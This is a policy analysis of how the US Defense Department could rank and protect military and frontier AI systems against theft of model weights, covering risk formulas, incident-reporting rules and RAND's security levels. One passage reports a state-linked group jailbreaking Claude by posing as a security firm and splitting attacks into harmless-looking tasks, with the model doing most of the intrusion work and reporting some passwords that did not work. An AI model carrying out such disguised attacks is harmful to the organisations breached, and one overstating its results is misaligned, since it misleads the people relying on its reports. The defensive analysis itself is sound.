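| System | Chance of a serious attempt in a year | Chance of success | Loss | Annual risk |
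|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 12 |
| Targeting model B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 | 5.4 |
| Logistics model C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Model A accounts for about two-thirds of the total risk of 17.9, and model B for most of the rest. Model C is the easiest to attack successfully but ranks last because its loss would matter little. A security team working only from a list of weaknesses would probably start with C.

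The order of A and B is sensitive to the estimates. If A's chance of success is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and B's chance of an attempt is 0.35 instead of 0.3, B ranks above A, 6.3 to 6. C's position is much more stable, since its loss would have to rise from 5 to 54 for it to match B.

Suppose each estimate could be half or double the true value, with chances capped at 1 and losses at 100. A's risk could then range from 1.5 to 40, B's from 0.7 to 36, and C's from 0.06 to 4. These ranges are extremes, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But the ranges for A and B overlap almost completely, so the DoD could more easily defend putting both in the same top group than funding A's security first.

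Errors of this size are realistic. The chance of success is the easiest of the three factors to investigate, because the DoD can pay skilled testers to attack the system and see how far they get. But the testers may lack the time, money and recruited insiders of a leading intelligence service. The chance of an attempt depends on the intentions of foreign governments, and the historical record is of limited help because thefts of weights can go unnoticed. Threat reports can improve this estimate.

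Loss may be the hardest factor to estimate. To put A at 100 and B at 60, someone has to compare years of a rival's faster weapons research with the failure of a targeting system in a war that may never happen. Officials can reasonably disagree about that comparison, and more data won't settle it. Two teams could make separate estimates and publish both within the department. A wide gap between the estimates would show where the ranking depends on judgement, and having them in writing would help the DoD meet Congress's demand that it be able to weigh competing requirements "in a transparent manner".

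### Cox's objections to matrices and formulas

Officials who distrust precise numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. They rate each as low, medium or high, and the cell where the ratings meet gives the priority. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that this method can make rankings worse. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

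In the example, multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance of success gives an overall likelihood of 9 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C. If "medium" likelihood starts at 10 per cent and "medium" loss runs from 34 to 66, B has low likelihood and medium loss, while C has medium likelihood and low loss. A symmetrical matrix therefore gives them the same priority, although B's risk is almost 11 times as high.

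A matrix can also rank a less risky system above a riskier one. A fourth system with a likelihood of 11 per cent and a loss of 34 would be medium on both scales and outrank B, even though its risk is only 3.7. This can happen with official scales too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix based on MIL-STD-882C, a DoD safety standard, that misranks two environmental hazards.

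Matrices perform worst when likelihood falls as impact rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that a random ranking is then better than the matrix, and that such cases are common. They could well occur among AI systems, because owners tend to protect their most valuable systems best, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. But valuable systems also attract more attempts. In the example, these two effects roughly cancel out, so the overall likelihoods are similar. The DoD can't assume that the effects will cancel out across its whole inventory.

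Numerical formulas avoid the problems of broad categories, but they can produce the wrong ranking if they treat related factors as independent. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examines a formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protection against terrorism. It is almost the same as the one in the example, with the chance of an attempt as the threat and the chance of success as the vulnerability. These factors aren't independent, because attackers choose targets partly for their weakness or value, so a change in one factor changes the others.

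NIST calls this behaviour "threat shifting". Attackers who meet a strong defence may wait, add resources, change their method or move to a less protected target. After securing model A, the DoD would therefore be wrong to assume that the chance of an attempt on model B stays at 0.3.

Cox's alternative is to predict how an attacker would respond to each possible defence, then choose the defence that gives the best result after that response. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him and his colleagues on the value of such two-level models. For the same three systems, suppose the attacker makes one attempt, knows the chances of success, and values each target at what the United States would lose. The attacker's expected gain is 20 from A, 18 from B and 2.5 from C. A and B are almost equally attractive because the large gap between them in the original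 ranking came mostly from the guess that attackers would try A twice as often.

Suppose the DoD can either halve the chance of success against A or cut the chances against both A and B by a quarter. If the attacker can adapt, the DoD does better to protect both. After the first option, the attacker would switch to B, for an expected gain of 18, while after the second its best choice would be A, for a gain of 15. By the original formula, however, the DoD should concentrate on A, because the first option removes 6 points of risk and the second only 4.35.

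This calculation also depends on assumptions. A leading intelligence service can attack A and B at the same time, it may misjudge their defences, and a rival may want a model for reasons that have little to do with American losses. Still, the comparison is useful because it tests a plan against the attacker's reaction, which the simple formula leaves out. Cox's objections are reasons for the DoD to avoid fine distinctions at the top of a list and any plan that leaves the second most attractive target exposed, but they aren't reasons to stop estimating risk.

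### How the United Kingdom rates contracts

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) avoids some of these difficulties by rating contracts instead of AI systems. Under its Cyber Security Model, the MOD team responsible for a purchase completes a risk assessment that gives the contract one of four cyber risk profiles. The supplier then reports on its own security in a questionnaire and needs an improvement plan if it falls short. It must also assess any work it subcontracts (UK MOD, *Cyber Security Model*). The current version took effect on 3 December 2025, when the MOD also reinstated annual reviews (UK MOD, *Implementation of CSM (v4) and revocation of Interim measures*, 2025).

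Each profile carries a fixed set of controls from Defence Standard 05-138, published as UK MOD's *Cyber Security Standard for Suppliers* (2024).

| Profile | Assessed cyber risk | Number of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, Basic | Very low | 3 |
| Level 1, Foundational | Low to moderate | 101 |
| Level 2, Advanced | High | 138 |
| Level 3, Expert | Substantial | 143 |

The largest increase in controls is from Level 0 to Level 1, where a supplier must add measures such as visitor logs, network diagrams and regular risk assessments. Level 2 makes multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) compulsory for critical systems. Level 3 adds threat intelligence but has only five more controls than Level 2, a small difference for a supplier targeted by a leading intelligence service. However, the MOD sets separate requirements for classified data, and individual contracts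 can require more.

Two features of the British system would help with commercial AI. First, the profile the MOD assigns sets the minimum controls regardless of the supplier's own risk assessment, and a supplier with several contracts must meet the highest level among them. Second, UK MOD's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026) makes clear that the controls also protect the supplier's business-critical operations in general and the data those operations need, whoever owns it. A company that sells access to a language model could hardly argue that this excludes the model's weights. US rules on CUI usually don't cover those weights. However, British certification applies to one legal entity, so the MOD would need to check whether a sister company holds the weights.

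The questions used to set the profile are less suitable. UK MOD's *Cyber Security Model Flowdown Risk Assessment* (2025), the form for subcontracts, covers the value of the work, the effect of a failure, the availability of other suppliers, access to MOD systems, and the amount and type of data. It has no questions about who might attack the supplier or how capable its AI is. A developer might supply a frontier model through an integrator for £40,000, receive no sensitive MOD data and have no access to MOD systems. Most of its answers would point to a low risk, even if the model's weights were among the most valuable in the world to a foreign intelligence service. The form would identify that risk only if it included questions about which governments would want a copy of the model and what they could do with it.

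## Using threat reports to revise the ranking

In the example with three invented systems, the 0.3 chance that model B, a targeting model, would face a serious attack within a year was a guess. The DoD can improve on that guess with threat reports, which are accounts of what attackers have done or plan to do, from a contractor's notice of a break-in to an intercepted message between foreign officials. Several channels already bring the DoD such reports, but most predate language models, and they don't cover some of the most valuable models.

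### From a detected intrusion to a changed priority

The main reporting duty comes from a standard DoD contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It applies to contractors' unclassified systems that hold covered defense information, roughly the CUI that a contractor receives or produces for a DoD contract. Suppose a company tunes model B on such information, and its security team notices that someone used an engineer's password to log in to a training server from an unfamiliar address.

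The team must look for evidence that the intruder reached the military information. It must also identify the affected computers, data and accounts, and check other systems on its network that the intruder may have entered. It must report to the DoD through an online portal within 72 hours of discovering the intrusion. If an intruder enters in January and the team notices in June, the DoD hears nothing until June. The company needs a DoD-approved digital certificate to file the report, and it could lose part of the 72 hours getting one if it doesn't already have it.

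If the team isolates malicious software, it sends a copy to the DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which analyses digital evidence and shares warnings with defence contractors. The company must keep exact copies of the affected systems, along with its network monitoring records, for at least 90 days after the report in case the DoD wants them. The DoD can also ask for access to equipment and can assess the damage.

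DC3 helps most when it compares cases. If the software matches a tool that a foreign intelligence service used against two other makers of targeting systems, the password theft looks like part of a campaign. The clause allows the DoD to share information with other organisations at risk and with counterintelligence investigators, among others.

But the clause doesn't require anyone to notify the officials who rank AI systems. The framework under section 1513 could add this step by having DC3 forward them every report that involves covered AI technology and by setting a deadline for a new estimate. The new estimate should cover every system that shares weights with the affected one.

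Integrators have a similar problem. A subcontractor reports an incident directly to the DoD and only has to give the company above it the incident number. This keeps sensitive details from a business partner that may also be a competitor, but it means an integrator can learn that its model supplier had an incident without learning whether the intruder accessed the model.

### What each source can see

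| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' reports to the DoD | Intrusions into unclassified systems with military information | Undetected intrusions and most commercial systems |
| NSA centres | Foreign plans, and patterns across many companies | Plans outside the NSA's collection |
| Cleared companies' counterintelligence reports | Approaches to employees and suspicious requests | Approaches that staff don't recognise or don't report |
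| AI developers' threat reports | Misuse of their own services | Stolen copies that run elsewhere |

The contract clause covers model B better than frontier model A. A developer's commercial weights usually aren't covered defense information, so the developer may not have to report their theft from its ordinary data centre. The clause also requires reports of incidents that affect "operationally critical support", but this means transport and logistics services that the government has designated as critical. A contractor might therefore have to report an attack that disabled logistics model C but not the theft of A's weights, even though A had 24 times C's risk in the original ranking.

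The clause also defines a cyber incident as actions taken "through the use of computer networks", which may not cover an employee carrying the weights out of the building on a portable drive.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it may learn of an attack before it happens. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center exchanges threat information with defence contractors and offers them services such as blocking connections to known malicious websites. The AI Security Center, which the NSA set up within the Collaboration Center in 2023, focuses on threats to AI. Of the four sources, the NSA is the most likely to discover that a foreign service wants model B in particular. The DoD suspended the next stage of CMMC in July 2026, but according to National Law Review (2026), the services of DC3 and the Collaboration Center remain available during the review and the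 reporting clause still applies.

Companies with government clearance to handle classified information must report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees them for the DoD. They must also report suspected espionage to the FBI. A typical contact might be a stranger who offers an engineer well-paid consulting work and then asks how the company trained model B. A network monitor would miss this contact because it involves no intrusion. The contact is also weak evidence on its own, since many such strangers really are recruiters. At a commercial laboratory, many of the researchers who can reach the base weights may have no clearance, and the company's reporting routines may not cover them.

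AI developers see how people use their services, so they can report misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and it broke into a small number of them. Its operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although some of the passwords it reported finding didn't work.

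Anthropic could see the whole campaign, which no single victim could have done, because the instructions passed through its own service. It can also check that service for attempts to copy a model through its outputs. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but it could not have shut off a stolen copy running on the group's own computers, which gives such groups a reason to want the weights.

The report is weak evidence about model B, because Anthropic didn't describe an attempt to steal military AI. It is more relevant to the chance that attacks succeed, since a group that automates most of its work can attempt more intrusions with the same staff. If this raised the chance of success by half for all three systems, their total risk would rise from 17.9 to about 26.9, but their ranking would stay the same.

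Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that other companies need to search their own networks. A developer also has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and that it catches misuse. Anthropic had informed the authorities before it published, so the DoD may have had better information than the public.

### How one report changes the ranking

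Suppose past cases show that a threat report appears for 70 per cent of the systems that attackers target and for 10 per cent of those they don't. Reports about systems that nobody targets are false alarms, caused for example by a real recruiter or an administrator who forgot to announce a test. If 1,000 systems like B each have a 0.3 chance of a serious attempt, we would expect attackers to target 300 of them, and 210 of those to have a report. Of the 700 that nobody targets, 70 would also have one. So 210 of the 280 systems with a report, or 75 per cent, would be targets.

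This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence:

chance after a report = (0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.75

B's chance of success was 0.3 and its loss was 60, so its annual risk rises from 5.4 to 0.75 × 0.3 × 60 = 13.5. B now ranks above A, whose risk was 12.

If B has no report, it is one of 720 such systems. Attackers target 90 of these, so the chance that B is a target falls to 0.125 and its risk falls to about 2.3. The size of this drop depends on how often targeting is detected. The table varies the detection rate and keeps false alarms at 10 per cent.

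| Detection rate | Chance after a report | B's risk | Chance without a report | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.75 | 13.5 | 0.125 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 5.4 | 0.30 | 5.4 |

At a detection rate of 10 per cent, reports are as common for systems that nobody targets as for real targets, so neither a report nor the absence of one gives a reason to revise the ranking.

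B's move to first place is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur in 15 per cent of cases instead of 10, a report raises B's risk only to 12, level with A. At 20 per cent, B's risk reaches only 10.8 and B stays second. Nobody has published false-alarm rates for military AI, and the DoD would have to estimate them from a small number of cases. One report is a good reason to investigate B at once and perhaps add temporary protection, but a weak reason to move a year's security budget from A to B.

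Officials also have to treat A consistently. If reports covered A as well as they cover B, the absence of a report about A would cut its chance of an attempt from 0.6 to 0.33 and its risk to 6.7. But A's weights are in a commercial data centre from which the DoD may receive no reports, so the chance should stay at 0.6. Otherwise A could drop down the ranking only because attempts against it went unreported.

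A report can also change the other factors in the formula. If the intruder in the training server got close to the weights, an attack on B probably had a higher chance of success than 0.3. If the intruder copied the weights, protecting them more strongly would do little against that attacker. The DoD would do better to assume that the enemy can study B, and so to retrain or replace it and give the new version the strongest protection.

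### Missing, late and secret reports

The most serious weakness of threat reports is that they omit undetected thefts, which are probably the work of the most capable attackers. Counting reports can even make a company with good monitoring look less secure than a careless competitor with the same attackers in its network, because the first company finds and reports more intrusions while the competitor reports none.

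The DoD could measure how often a contractor detects theft by paying testers to steal a harmless dummy file from it. If the testers succeed ten times and the security team notices once, a lack of theft reports from that contractor is weak evidence that no thefts occurred. Ten trials would give only a rough detection rate, but that would be better than assuming all contractors detect attacks equally well.

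A second distortion arises because the contract clause only requires contractors to report incidents that compromise a system or could harm it, so a deceptive email that a filter blocks will usually go unreported. The reports therefore reflect attacks that got some way in, but the DoD wants to revise its estimate of how likely an attempt is. A well-defended model could appear to attract few attacks only because its defences stop them early.

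Reports can also come too late. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published in mid-November. That is quick for a public report on espionage, but too slow to help anyone deciding what to protect in the meantime. The delay is a bigger problem for new models. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 sets an objective of putting new AI models on DoD platforms within 30 days of their public release. At that speed, officials would usually have to rank a model before anyone had reported a threat to it.

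The best intelligence is often classified, which limits who can act on it. The NSA might learn from an intercepted message that a rival wants model B, but B's developer may have few employees with the clearance to be told. Sudden new protection around B could also alert the rival that the NSA is listening. The NSA could give the officials who maintain the ranking a revised probability without the evidence behind it, but they could not check whether it rested on a DC3 report they had already counted.

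Companies often prefer to keep incidents quiet, since disclosure can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. In 2024 the New York Times reported that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. That may have been correct, but OpenAI made the judgement alone, and intelligence agencies have more information for making such judgements.

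The DoD tries to make contractors less reluctant to report. Under its rules, officials must not treat a report by itself as evidence of poor security, and the contract clause requires the government to protect a company's commercial secrets. But the DoD may release a contractor's report outside the department for any lawful government purpose, subject to other restrictions. A cautious lawyer could still advise a client to report only what the clause requires.

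### The House proposal for AI incident reports

Section 1501 of the same House draft would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a central programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities that arise when the department develops, tests, procures or uses AI. One official would receive the reports, look for recurring problems and issue alerts. The draft requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline in hours.

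The official would sort each case by whether it needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. Department-wide cases would require a written plan to correct the problem, and the DoD would have to confirm any fixes in the plan before continuing to use the system. Congress would receive annual reports from 2027 to 2031. The programme is also meant to inform procurement and cybersecurity decisions, so it would be a good source for revising the ranking.

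To address companies' reluctance to report, the draft would give contractors and subcontractors at any tier a protected channel and bar the DoD from taking adverse contract action against anyone based on a good-faith report alone. The DoD could still act on the failure behind the report, which is reasonable but may limit how safe contractors feel.

The definitions don't cover theft well. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, goes beyond its approved limits, performs much worse than it should, or behaves in a way that could have caused serious harm. When a spy copies the weights, the system does none of these things. The flaw that let the spy in might count as a vulnerability, but that definition covers mission performance, system integrity, safety and unintended behaviour, not secrecy. As drafted, the programme would reveal tampering and malfunctions far better than theft.

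The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, has the more useful definition. Its "covered incidents" include theft of model weights, credible evidence of attempted theft, attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access through insiders, poisoned training data and compromised suppliers. To revise B's 0.3, the DoD needs evidence of such attempts. But the bill defines a covered contractor as a company that supplies a "frontier" model, a term it reserves for general-purpose and other large-scale models that the secretary designates, so the supplier of a small targeting model would probably not be covered.

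The House programme has advanced further. According to MeriTalk, it was among the technology provisions of the bill that the House committee approved in June. The full House passed its defence bill by 216-212 on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes most of the opposition to Democrats' objections to the war with Iran, over which they had also blocked the Senate version. Staff from the two chambers began reconciling their bills in September. In Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (17 November 2026), the law firm Holland & Knight considered enactment likely but expected no floor action before December. The programme is still a proposal, and negotiators can change its definitions or drop it.

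### Duplicate reports and the general US rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 requires a general reporting rule for companies in 16 sectors, including information technology and the defence industry. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, is writing the rule. Its 2024 proposal would require companies to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

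CISA missed its September 2026 target for the rule and sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the review was still open on 11 November. The duties are therefore not yet in force, and the final terms are unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

CIRCIA could fill the largest gap in the DoD's own clause. Its proposed rule covers a substantial loss of confidentiality whether or not the company has a defence contract, so a large AI laboratory would probably have to report the theft of its commercial weights. These reports would be the first regular source of evidence about attacks on systems like model A. They would go to CISA, though, and would help the DoD only if CISA passed them on quickly.

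The same rule could mean more paperwork for defence contractors. A breach at the company that tuned model B could require one report to the DoD and another to CISA. Another proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would make certain AI developers report to the Secretary of Commerce as well. It would cover serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). In the first three days after a breach, the people writing these reports may also be trying to remove the intruder.

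Duplicate reports can also distort the ranking. Two independent reports about B would raise its chance of an attempt from 0.3 to 0.95 and its risk to 17.2. If both describe the same stolen password, the right figures are still 0.75 and 13.5. Analysts can avoid this error only if they can tell that both reports describe the same incident. The DoD already assigns each report a number, and CISA could ask for that number on its own form.

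CIRCIA offers a partial remedy, because a report to another agency can satisfy the duty to report to CISA if the two agencies have agreed to share substantially similar information. National Law Review warns, however, that each company must check that the agreement covers its case. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). An agreement between CISA and the DoD would spare contractors the second report. For the agreement to help with the ranking, CISA would also have to send the DoD reports from commercial AI laboratories.

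## Matching protection against theft to the attacker

To choose how to protect a model, the DoD has to know who might steal it as well as how much the theft would matter. A criminal group that wants model B, the hypothetical targeting model, may give up if a stolen password doesn't lead to the weights, but a leading intelligence service has other ways in and can keep trying for years.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, designed to match security measures to the attackers they are meant to stop. The researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report.

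### Five classes of attacker

The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking: running malicious code, stealing passwords, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, signal interception, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and bribery or blackmail of staff. Some methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

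RAND then defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), the size of operation each can mount. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses these definitions.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
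| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but RAND put them in the same class because defending against each costs about the same.

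The experts scored how feasible each of the 38 methods was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A measure against a given method belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods were feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also has every measure from SL1 to SL3.

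Whether an operation is OC4 or OC5 depends more on the priority a state gives it than on which state runs it. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they mount only a handful at OC5. To choose between SL4 and SL5, the DoD therefore has to consider how badly a state wants the model, as well as whether it wants it at all. The expense of theft is unlikely to deter anyone, since GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, almost eight times the budget of an OC4 operation.

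Of the three invented systems, SL3 might be enough for the logistics model, because criminals and insiders are the most likely to steal it. The targeting model would need at least SL4. Frontier model A would need SL5 if a rival state considered it one of the few targets worth spending a billion dollars to steal.

These levels are based on expert judgement rather than on trials in which testers attacked laboratories at each level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND describes its lists of measures as a rough guide, not a complete standard, so the DoD couldn't simply copy them into a contract.

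### Fewer copies and shared control

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the least protected one. At SL2, a company keeps weights on servers and never on laptops. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies for convenience. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project on the highest level, said that developers sometimes still had weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2.

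RAND's SL3 also limits how many people have access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on them with limited output, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of the experts wanted to reduce access to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can make this dispute matter less, because most researchers need to use the weights but don't need to read them.

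Requiring several people to approve an action protects against one corrupt employee or one stolen identity. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and a new full copy needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect. Without the wait, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

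A company can enforce shared control with cryptography instead of relying on staff to follow rules. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests splitting the secret that unlocks an operation so that no one person holds all of it. Splitting the secret doesn't help if an intelligence service recruits everyone who holds a part, or if a reviewer overlooks one malicious line in a long program.

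### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a network. But the chips must decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls the server, such as an administrator at the cloud host, may then be able to read them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip has a protected area and a secret identity key from the factory. When it starts, it uses the key to sign a record of the software it is running. The model's owner checks the signature and the record, and sends the weights only if the software is an approved version. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip decrypts them inside the protected area and releases only the model's answers.

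This should stop a dishonest administrator or malicious software on the host's machines, so a developer could use another company's data centre without trusting all of its staff. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it is important. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have since published a paper with a design for running models this way. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says the paper goes well beyond RAND's brief directions.

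The hardware isn't yet secure against the strongest attackers, however. RAND found in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips lacked protection against physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues found much the same in March 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers don't claim that the hardware can resist someone who takes it apart. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. Chip designers need years to add new security features, so buyers who want them for 2029 have to negotiate now.

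### Isolated networks and guarded buildings

An isolated network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so a hacker abroad can't simply log in. Thiergart and colleagues propose two zones, one inside the other. Researchers would work in the outer zone, a large isolated network that may extend over several sites. The most sensitive weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within it. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only tested and signed code. Researchers could then try out new code in the outer zone without exposing those weights to it.

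Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. Thiergart and colleagues are still unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a leading state. If none can, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

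Isolation failed to stop Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, which reached an isolated plant through the plant's suppliers. Theft is harder than sabotage, though, because the thief also has to get the weights out.

Physical security guards against people stealing drives, attaching hidden devices or replacing cables. At SL3, at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints must separate the machines from public areas. At SL4, no one can enter alone or in a pair without further approval. SL5 requires armed guards, supervision of everyone who enters, and frequent searches for drill holes, hidden devices and swapped parts.

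The SL5 draft borrows room requirements from the US standard for buildings that hold the most restricted intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and visitors enter through two interlocking doors. Metal shielding blocks the equipment's radio emissions, because a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data from them. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible outside locked containers.

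None of this protects a copy on a ship or in a vehicle. RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which are unlikely at a data centre in Virginia but ordinary risks near a front line. A model that needs SL5 should probably not leave the data centre.

### Limits on outgoing data

A company can also slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how much data can leave the hardware that stores them. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 terabyte in total. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. If the hardware let out only 1 gigabyte per day, the same theft would take 1,000 days.

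The thief may not need the whole file. Many models still work well if each weight is rounded to half a byte, which would reduce this model to 500 gigabytes. Some large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities, which would leave 125 gigabytes. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size.

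| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| RAND's SL4 example: 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| RAND's SL5 limit: 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months |

The SL5 limit is 12 times looser than the SL4 example for a model of this size. The SL5 limit covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper, and several people must review each release. The SL4 cap applies to continuous network connections, and an SL5 system with such connections needs that cap too. But a fixed number of gigabytes suits some models better than others, so the DoD would do better to set every limit in proportion to the model's size.

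A hardware cap works even if nobody notices the theft, so it is valuable against a skilled attacker. The more users a service has, the harder the cap is for them to tolerate. If each user receives 5,000 words a day at about six bytes a word, the SL4 cap of 137 megabytes a day is enough for roughly 4,600 people. A service with two million such users would send out 60 gigabytes a day, and a thief who could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic could take the full terabyte in 17 days.

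The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such caps. Some called them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. On these figures, caps suit a classified system with a few thousand users but not a public chatbot.

Caps also fail for small models. The submarine detector's 100 million weights take up about 100 megabytes at one byte each, and could be copied out over the 100-megabit connection in eight seconds. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs users need, and call for other controls when they aren't. For the detector, those would be isolation, encryption and control over who can touch the hardware.

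### Work towards SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and expected that companies would need help from the national security agencies to achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, aims to make it possible for developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its participants include AI developers, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

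The first draft of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but this doesn't commit either company to anything.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about facilities that only run finished models. It describes an SL5 facility of this kind that the researchers believe companies could build today with proven technology. The facility would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. For example, prompts could enter through one diode, but nothing could leave through it. The drawbacks are fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access.

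Those limits would inconvenience a commercial developer but suit many military uses, and RAND recommends the design for national security. Training is harder to protect, because researchers keep changing the code and need large amounts of new data. The DoD could therefore protect its own copy of a model at SL5 years before the developer can do the same for the original.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft's recommendations as basic and notes that the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft belongs to the Special Publication 800 series, which Congress told the DoD to draw on for the section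 1513 framework. The programme for NIST's July workshop (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a separate RAND standard for SL3.

Researchers outside government want faster progress but differ on how to get it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort aimed directly at the top level. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a phased standard that starts with current best practice and that governments could write into procurement. The phased approach is better for contracts, since the DoD can't enforce a level that nobody can meet. But a developer that waits for the last phase before it designs a building will be years late, so the two proposals work best together. Both would also need research that IAPS considers underfunded, such as work on chips that leak information through their power use or timing.

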